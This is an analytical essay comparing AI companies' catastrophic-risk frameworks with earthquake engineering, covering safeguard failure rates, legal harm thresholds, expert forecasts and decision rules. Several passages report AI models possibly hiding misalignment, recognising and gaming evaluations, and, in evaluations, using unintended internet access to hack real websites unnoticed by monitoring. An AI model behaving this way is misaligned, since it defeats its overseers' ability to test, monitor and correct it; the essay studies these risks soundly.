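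Figures like 4.4%, or the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, are averages over a particular set of attempts. They don't measure the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them, repeated attempts may lead OpenAI to close the account, and Astra has other safeguards besides refusal. The true probability could therefore be far lower, though it could be higher for a skilled attacker with a new technique.

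Engineers solve the equivalent problem with a fragility curve. For an AI safeguard, the curve would give the chance of failure at each level of attacker skill and effort. A developer could then require, for example, at most a 1% chance that a three-person team of a given skill level gets past the safeguards in a month. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks contain no such requirement. Without one, a company whose safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts and another whose safeguards stop 99.9% could both say they had sufficiently minimised the risk, although ten times as many attempts would get past the first company's safeguards.

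A developer could set this kind of target without knowing how many people will try to make a weapon. The target would be the allowed chance of failure once a capable team makes a serious attempt, just as FEMA's 2.5% target for hospitals applies once MCER shaking occurs, however rare that is. The developer's target would have to rest partly on judgement, as FEMA's does, and testers would need many trials to check it. Even 300 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. But critics would at least know what the company was trying to achieve.

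*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes a related objection. It calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but says the sections on safeguards mostly specify no level of assurance, so the framework is "[not] much of a commitment". OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards as illustrations and lets its advisory group judge what level is sufficient in each case. Anthropic responds to the same problem by arguing that nobody can yet specify the details in advance and that a flexible standard leaves room to learn. Both replies explain why the companies don't prescribe particular safeguards, but they are less convincing as reasons for not stating how often the safeguards may fail.

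The most detailed outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and most had not specified the capability level at which they would pause development. Some of the low scores reflect the choice to build a framework on severity. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore raise their scores substantially without new science, by adopting practices that at least one competitor already follows.

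### Severity floors in law

Lawmakers count much smaller harms as severe than the companies do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

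The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban on release and brought the definitions close to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

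The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the most explicit about likelihood. Developers who sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, in words or numbers. They also agree to define in advance the levels of risk they consider acceptable, usually by describing model capabilities, and to leave a safety margin. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic.

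| Source | Minimum harm | How likelihood comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Considered when judging safeguards, with no numerical limit |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to global stability | Users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe |
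| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | Close to California's after amendment |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | Developers estimate probability, in numbers or words |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California law but would fall below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. OpenAI handles this difference with a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a floor of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It has three capability tiers, and the upper two for biology and cybersecurity closely match High and Critical. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm as well as its severity, but the document gives neither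 the estimates nor the probability that would be too high. The lower floor therefore makes more incidents count as catastrophic without changing the capability descriptions that trigger stronger safeguards.

None of these laws sets a numerical risk target comparable to the earthquake codes' 1% risk of collapse in 50 years. A regulator can find a company in breach for failing to publish or follow a framework, but would have no numerical standard for showing that the framework accepts too much risk.

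### The cost of declaring a threshold

A developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to delay a product, spend more on computing and refuse customers. This gives it a reason to find that the model is still below the threshold, and it runs the tests and interprets the results itself. The reason gets stronger as the safeguards get more demanding. Building codes largely avoid this problem because building owners don't draw the hazard maps.

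The companies respond that they act before they are certain a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra, at some disadvantage to each, and both have given outside experts a role in testing or review. These cases suggest that companies don't always deny crossing a threshold when admitting it would hurt them. But we can't tell from them how often a company has decided in its own favour when the evidence was ambiguous, because outsiders usually see only the conclusion.

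A company can also change the requirement instead of the finding. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the threats that its security standard had to cover. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it publicly. The change may well have reflected a realistic view of what the company could defend against, but it also made ASL-3 easier to meet just before the company activated it. Code committees also change their requirements, as the Project 17 dispute shows, but no builder can change them alone shortly before an inspection.

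Companies may be more candid about meeting a threshold if doing so requires less of them. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, it did not have to stop anything. The announcement was also in a prospectus, where leaving out something important can make a company liable to investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A threshold that requires little of a company is useful as a warning, but it provides less protection if the warning is correct.

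### When rivals have weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the other developer. Separately, OpenAI's advisory group considers other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

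The argument for the clause is that attackers can choose which model to use. If an equally capable unfiltered model is available, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and still inconvenience honest users. Anthropic makes a similar argument about careful companies losing influence, but says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't. It commits to following them when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Google DeepMind has also warned that one company's security measures have much less value to society if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

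Critics worry that such clauses will lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But one careless developer with a capable model could lower everyone else's standard to just above its own. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once an unprotected model is widely available, weaker filters elsewhere add little to that risk.

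Building codes have no clause of this kind. A hospital is still worth strengthening if the one across the street is weak, and the town would need it even more after an earthquake. Misuse of AI is different to the extent that attackers can switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. The argument is less persuasive for harm that a model causes by itself, since an unmonitored Astra is no safer when a rival's model is also unmonitored.

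## What is known about the probability of AI catastrophe

A company can promise to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below some limit only if it can estimate that risk. Researchers have tried to estimate it with expert surveys and models of particular kinds of attack. They have also run a laboratory trial of some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Nearly all the resulting numbers depend partly on judgement, and those judgements often differ by large factors.

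### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the survey asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that large language models (LLMs) had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

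The reported rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore accurate, but nobody has observed it. The same experts gave both figures, and the second is their guess about a hypothetical situation. On a hazard map, the two figures would correspond to return periods of about 330 and 66 years.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gets similar figures from a simple model of lone attackers, based on past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The model assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the model equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.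 If a typical epidemic killed only a tenth as many people, the estimate of 12,000 deaths would be ten times too high, even if the probabilities were exactly right.

The two epidemic estimates do little to confirm each other, because both rely on expert judgement and the experts probably had the same few historical attacks in mind. Agreement was more reassuring around Puget Sound, where two very different kinds of evidence, geological traces and recorded small earthquakes, gave intervals of 265 and 280 years.

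*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute. In it, 77 people estimated the chance that an attack or laboratory accident would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. If an analyst averaged the answers, as seismologists do with a logic tree, the highest quarter would contribute at least 0.25 percentage points to the mean and the lowest quarter almost nothing. The mean could therefore depend more on who was invited than on what the participants know.

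### The trial with 153 novices

The 77 respondents also predicted the result of an experiment, which gave a rare chance to check their forecasts. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates how AI affects biology, had run a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory, with all the materials they needed but few instructions. Their tasks were related to reconstructing a virus. The three most important were to grow human cells and keep them alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid, and to produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use LLMs. The researchers had the biosecurity safeguards removed from some of these models.

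Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of the group with LLMs (4 of 77 people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without (5 of 76). With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of LLMs runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial could therefore easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. But its results are hard to reconcile with the 10-point rise assumed in the bioterrorism model, at least for these tasks and the LLMs of mid-2025.

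The result is even harder to reconcile with the forecasts. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without LLMs and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 people in the LLM group would have succeeded, instead of four. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other questions, came closest, with 8% and 16%. Laboratory expertise seems to have helped little in predicting how beginners would do, although the groups of forecasters were small.

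Sixty-five of the respondents answered again after seeing the result. Their median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and thirty did not change it. Their median was 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without.

These modest changes make sense because the trial measured only one input to the risk, the chance that a novice in a stocked laboratory can complete certain steps. It did not measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials, or how much an LLM would help someone who already had laboratory skills. Any of these could raise the risk even if novices did no better than in the trial.

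The result also applies only to the models that the participants used. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model could help people with basic training make known weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the models had changed and Anthropic was not judging success at the same tasks. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected that a repeat of the trial would find a success rate with LLMs of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since AI has been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

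### A cyberattack model, input by input

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a modeller has far more data on them than on biological attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models, each of a different type of attack. Murray works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. In simplified form, each model calculates:

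expected yearly damage = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious software there. Each p is the chance of completing a step after the previous ones have succeeded. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

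An invented attack with three steps shows how the inputs combine if AI increases each of them by half:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Success at step 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Success at step 2 | 40% | 60% |
| Success at step 3 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $114 million |

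No input changes dramatically, but the expected damage is more than eleven times as high. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the six inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5. If the errors are all in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 64. Independence is doubtful when the same experts estimate every input, because someone who overrates AI's help with one step may well overrate it with the others.

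The figures for the world without AI are partly measured. Murray and colleagues based them on past cases and data about known attackers, and had an expert check each model. For the effect of AI, the only direct measurements are scores on two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Nobody has measured how many more criminals would launch attacks if an AI could solve a given Cybench task, so the researchers had to ask for estimates.

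The researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the nine models. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other models, the researchers had LLMs simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of the total damage.

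The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and about the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no fixed limit. Their disagreement about AI's effect also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The LLM-simulated experts predicted smaller increases in these quantities and gave narrower ranges. A narrow range from an LLM is not evidence that the answer is well known, and it could make the final distribution look too precise.

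The best AI systems available during the study increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. All four kinds of input contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause across the models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that the numbers are worth publishing because experts can see exactly which input they disagree about. Cornell made much the same argument for his table of earthquake contributions in 1968. The argument is good, but readers who dispute the number of future attackers mostly have to wait for evidence, whereas those who disputed Cornell's assumption about a fault could look for it in the geology.

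### Estimates of human extinction

Estimates of extinction risk from AI are usually personal judgments rather than outputs of a model whose inputs a critic could check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found a median estimate of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

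Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%. This outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The difference between the two medians must come from the wording or from which researchers happened to get each question, and it is as large as the first estimate.

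It is also hard to know whom to believe. The superforecasters built their record on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can score their forecast for 2100 in time to use it. Even their figure of 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, which is a strong reason to take the risk seriously. But a developer cannot work out from either 0.38% or 5% how good a particular safeguard on its next model needs to be.

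### How Anthropic argues that its risk is low

AI companies do have to make decisions about particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had as of July 15, including an unreleased one somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Its most detailed argument concerns misalignment, in which a model acts in ways that its developer or a reasonable person would object to. A misaligned model with access to important systems might, for example, sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers.

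Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds. One is misalignment that it already knows about. Another is unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, which it calls pervasive. The third is unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total is then:

risk = Σ P × H × U

For each kind, P is the probability that it exists, H is the harm expected if it exists and nothing stops it, and U is the fraction of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. This has the same form as a probability-weighted rule, but Anthropic fills in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

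Phrases are hard to multiply because readers can assign different numbers to them. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that 30% of the harm gets through. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%. Multiplying P by U then gives 0.3% for the first reader and 5% for the second, even though both accept all of Anthropic's claims. But a figure of 0.3% would suggest more precision than the evidence can support.

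It is also hard to combine several arguments about the same probability. Anthropic gives four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and a review of the actual training, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from these four arguments that it is "very unlikely". If each argument had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all four would be wrong only 0.16% of the time.

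But the arguments all depend on the models being unable to hide signs of serious misalignment, because much of Anthropic's evidence is that it looked for such signs and found none. Anthropic's first claim is that models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to hide them, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. If there is a 5% chance that the models can hide misalignment well enough to defeat all four arguments, then the chance that all four fail is at least 5%, about 30 times what it would be if their errors were independent.

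Together, the claims would make the covered risk "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become less certain of its reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported this as a worse verdict than the one Anthropic gave itself in February. Analysts who use seismic logic trees build in similar caution, but they state how much weight they gave each pessimistic model.

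In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the more cautious rating but doubts several of the claims behind it. Anthropic considers eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and claims that its list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that we learn little about the ways nobody thought of by showing that these eight are unlikely. Seismic hazard models, by contrast, include a background rate for earthquakes on unmapped faults.

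He also questioned whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Because Anthropic's monitoring missed actual incidents, this is stronger evidence than a general doubt about monitoring.

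METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

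Jurkovic and colleagues did not accept that Anthropic had shown its models to be aligned. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. If they are right, the low rating will not apply to much more capable models, even if Anthropic keeps all the same safeguards.

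Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a second review, which covered the risks from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This agreement is stronger evidence because METR had seen more of the data, but METR too gave its conclusion in words rather than numbers.

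### How the evidence compares with seismology's

Seismologists disagree by a factor of ten or more about the probability of a large earthquake at New Madrid, but they can base their estimates on sand deposits and the movement of GPS stations. Large earthquakes leave traces that last for thousands of years. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no interval between events to measure. This makes it much harder to estimate a probability, though analysts can still describe how a catastrophe might happen with little added difficulty.

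Seismologists can use the Gutenberg-Richter law to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones, but researchers have no such law for AI. They can't estimate the number of engineered epidemics from a hundred cases of someone using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, because an epidemic would need different people, skills and materials. AI incidents can reveal weak safeguards, but they provide little evidence about the frequency of catastrophe.

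Scenarios are also less reliable for AI misuse than for earthquakes, because people can respond to a safeguard by trying another method, while a fault is unaffected by building codes. Their success rate before the safeguard may therefore not apply afterwards, and a developer's scenario based on one method may become out of date. Scenarios that specify an attacker's resources and goal should stay useful longer than those that specify each step, since the attacker can change the steps more easily.

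New models cause a similar problem. Another century of watching a fault adds to what seismologists know about it, whereas the novice trial started to go out of date as soon as better models appeared. A scenario such as a novice making a known weapon stays useful for longer. But a new model may make possible something that nobody has written a scenario for, and neither method protects against that.

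The developer creates part of the hazard. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Anyone who estimated the risk from tests of the filters would have been wrong about those exchanges, however good the tests were. Outsiders have trouble correcting for this because the developer also holds most of the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system would try to escape control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Nuclear regulators set up the SSHAC process after a comparable dispute, but those experts could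 all work from the same data.

AI developers have an advantage over earthquake engineers, however, because they create the hazard. A developer can delay a model, retrain it or decide not to release it, while no city can postpone an earthquake. Engineers can shake part of a building in a laboratory, but they can't make a fault rupture repeatedly to study the results. A developer can run a model through the same dangerous task before release, as many times as its budget allows.

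Suppose a model completes 100,000 test runs without a serious failure. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Seismologists don't have data this good on large earthquakes. But if customers use the model ten million times, there could still be about 300 serious failures at that rate, so even a large test may be too small for a widely used model.

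Tests may also fail to resemble real use. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and a model that recognises an evaluation might behave better than it would elsewhere. Cotra points out that good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the model to game them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as the models improve. The advantage of testing may therefore be shrinking as the possible harm grows.

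How much testing can reveal also depends on who would cause the harm. For misuse, testing can measure how much a model helps with an attack and how often its safeguards fail, but not how many people will attempt one. For misalignment, the model itself would make the attempts, so a developer could in principle measure both how often it tries and how often it succeeds. But a model would have the most reason to behave well in those tests.

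## When a consequence trigger decides better than a risk estimate

Developers can sometimes choose a safeguard without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. They only need to know whether the probability is above the level at which the safeguard's expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If the possible harm is large enough, that level can be lower than any credible estimate, and developers can then decide based on severity alone.

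### The break-even probability

Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and removes a share e of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. If the yearly probability of the catastrophe is p without the safeguard, the safeguard prevents an average loss of e × p × L a year. It is worth having if this is more than C. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = C / (eL)

LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, used the same comparison to study a proposed US rule on the documents travellers need at land borders. They had a model of expected terrorism losses but no good way to estimate how much the rule would reduce them, so they solved for e, the fraction of the risk removed, instead of p. With expected losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, the rule had to remove between 7% and 13% of the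 risk to justify its cost. They warn that such a figure is the reduction a regulation needs to achieve, and that the actual reduction may be smaller.

Suppose an AI safeguard costs $1 billion a year and removes 80% of the risk of a catastrophe, and experts put the yearly probability of that catastrophe anywhere from 0.01% to 5%.

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Break-even probability | Decision |
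|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 12.5% | Not worth the cost on any estimate |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Depends on the estimate |
| $50 trillion | 0.0025% | Worth the cost on every estimate |

The risk estimate affects the decision only for losses between $25 billion and $12.5 trillion. A developer could therefore adopt a consequence trigger that requires this safeguard whenever the possible loss is above $12.5 trillion. Paying forecasters to narrow the probability range would not change the decision for losses that large, but it might for a $1 trillion loss.

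The $12.5 trillion trigger still depends on a probability, because it is calculated from the lowest estimate. If a credible expert put the probability at one in 100 million a year, the trigger would rise to $125 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. A consequence trigger can work without a good estimate of the probability, but only if there is a minimum that nobody can seriously argue the probability falls below.

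It also needs evidence that the safeguard works. If the safeguard removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability for a $50 trillion loss would be 0.2%, which is back inside the range of estimates. A developer can learn about e by testing its filters, even if p stays unknown.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty is "bounded", meaning that analysts can give a range but no probabilities within it. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits could be anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion. The regulation should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He contrasts this with pure Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe the outcomes but can't assign them any probabilities. Break-even analysis doesn't settle those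 cases, because there is no probability estimate to compare with the break-even probability, p*.

### When the worst harms also matter most on average

A developer with a limited budget has to decide which harms to guard against first. A consequence trigger puts the most severe harms first, and a probability-weighted rule gives the same order only if severe harms are not too much rarer than moderate ones.

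Earthquakes meet this condition when measured by energy released. They become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude (the Gutenberg-Richter law), while the energy each one releases rises about 32-fold. Suppose a region averages ten earthquakes of about magnitude 6 every century, one of magnitude 7 every century and one of magnitude 8 every thousand years. If a magnitude 6 earthquake releases one unit of energy, the three sizes contribute an average of about 10, 32 and 100 units per century. The largest earthquakes release most of the energy, even though a given century will probably not contain one.

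The general condition depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the yearly rate of harms of size x or more follows a power law:

rate(x) ∝ x^(−α)

If the tail exponent is α, harms ten times as large are 10^α times as rare, so they contribute 10^(1−α) times as much to the expected loss. Larger harms therefore contribute more when α is below 1 and less when it is above 1. When α is below 1, ranking by severity gives the same order as ranking by expected loss. For earthquake energy, α is about 2/3, because earthquakes that release 10^1.5 times as much energy are about a tenth as frequent.

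But damage differs from energy, much of which goes into shaking places where few people live. For peak acceleration at a single site, shaking twice as strong is often about four times as rare, which is a tail exponent of 2. The same earthquakes can therefore have an exponent below 1 for energy and above 1 for peak acceleration. Anyone who uses the energy figures to argue for a severity rule has to show that the harm people care about is distributed like energy.

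There have been too few AI incidents to estimate an exponent. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, describe losses from catastrophes as usually fat-tailed, so an extreme event can be far worse than earlier ones. This is some reason to expect the largest harms to dominate. But they argue that society often shouldn't try to eliminate a source of catastrophe, for example by banning deepwater drilling.

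In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed how badly rankings can fail in the opposite case. He examined the grids that many organisations use to sort hazards by likelihood and severity. In one example, each hazard is scored from 0 to 1 on both scales and its two scores add up to 0.75, so the more severe hazards are less likely. The grid splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 is rated medium because its severity is high, while one with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is rated low. Yet the expected harm is 0.09 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Every hazard in the low cell has a higher expected harm than every hazard in the medium cells, so a manager would do better choosing at random than following the ratings.

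A rule based only on severity could do even worse. Suppose one misuse of AI would cause $100 billion of damage and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, while another would cause $1 billion and has a 1% chance. The expected losses are $100,000 and $10 million a year. A developer that ranked them by severity would spend first on the $100 billion misuse, even though its expected loss is a hundredth of the other's.

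Some safety standards specify how much rarer an accident must be as it gets deadlier. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes limits in which the yearly probability of n or more deaths can be at most C/n^α, where the constant C sets how strict the limit is. With α = 1, the limit is risk-neutral, and an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely. With α = 2, it must be 100 times less likely, which reflects people's greater aversion to large disasters. If a regulator allowed accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, it would allow accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years with α = 1 and once in 10 million years with α = 2. AI companies could use such a limit to specify how much more reliable their safeguards must be against harms that kill millions than against harms that kill thousands.

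### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists agree that you can reject an option without knowing any probabilities if another option is at least as good whatever happens, and sometimes better. But each of the remaining options usually does best in some circumstances. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that no rule for choosing among them is best in every case, and that a rule can at most be reasonable.

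To see how the rules differ, suppose a developer can release a new model with its ordinary safeguards, add the $1 billion safeguard from the earlier example, or withhold the model for a year and lose benefits worth $150 billion. Either nobody will try to use the model to cause a catastrophe, or somebody will try and, unless prevented, will cause a $1 trillion loss. The $1 billion safeguard reduces that loss by 80% on average.

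| Option | Loss if no attack comes | Loss if an attack comes | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Stronger safeguard | 1 | 201 | 201 | 51 |
| Withhold the model | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Under the maximin rule, a developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is withholding the model, because its $150 billion is the smallest figure in the "largest loss" column.

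Minimax regret measures how much worse each outcome is than the best the developer could have achieved in the same circumstances. If an attack comes, withholding the model would have been best, so the regret from using the stronger safeguard is $201 billion minus $150 billion, or $51 billion. If no attack comes, the regret from withholding is $150 billion. Under this rule, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the stronger safeguard. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases.

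Infrastructure planners often use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), they like it because it is conservative and doesn't require probabilities. But its result depends on the size of the worst case. If the possible loss in the table were above about $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, a developer using minimax regret would also withhold the model, even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't take probability into account.

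A developer that has a range of probabilities can do better by using it. If estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, the expected loss with the stronger safeguard is at most $11 billion, so adding it is better than withholding the model, which loses $150 billion. The stronger safeguard is better than the ordinary ones only if the probability is above 0.125%, a threshold that falls within the range. A cautious rule is to choose the option whose highest expected loss across the range is lowest. That loss is $50 billion for ordinary safeguards and $11 billion for the stronger one, so the developer should add the stronger safeguard.

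Minimax regret can also use a range of probabilities. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat them aggressively, and who knows only that the probability of illness lies in some interval. The doctor minimises the largest regret by treating the patient aggressively if the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even probability. The same rule applies to the choice between the two kinds of safeguard. The midpoint of 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%, far above the break-even probability of 0.125%, so the developer should again add the stronger safeguard.

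When a range covers several orders of magnitude, its midpoint is roughly half the highest estimate. If the highest estimate were 0.2% instead of 5%, the midpoint would be 0.105%, and the developer would keep its ordinary safeguards. One pessimistic expert can therefore determine which safeguards the developer uses, much as one expert's ground-motion model raised the average in the Livermore study of nuclear plants. The rule avoids assigning probabilities within the range, but it does so by giving great weight to the expert with the highest estimate.

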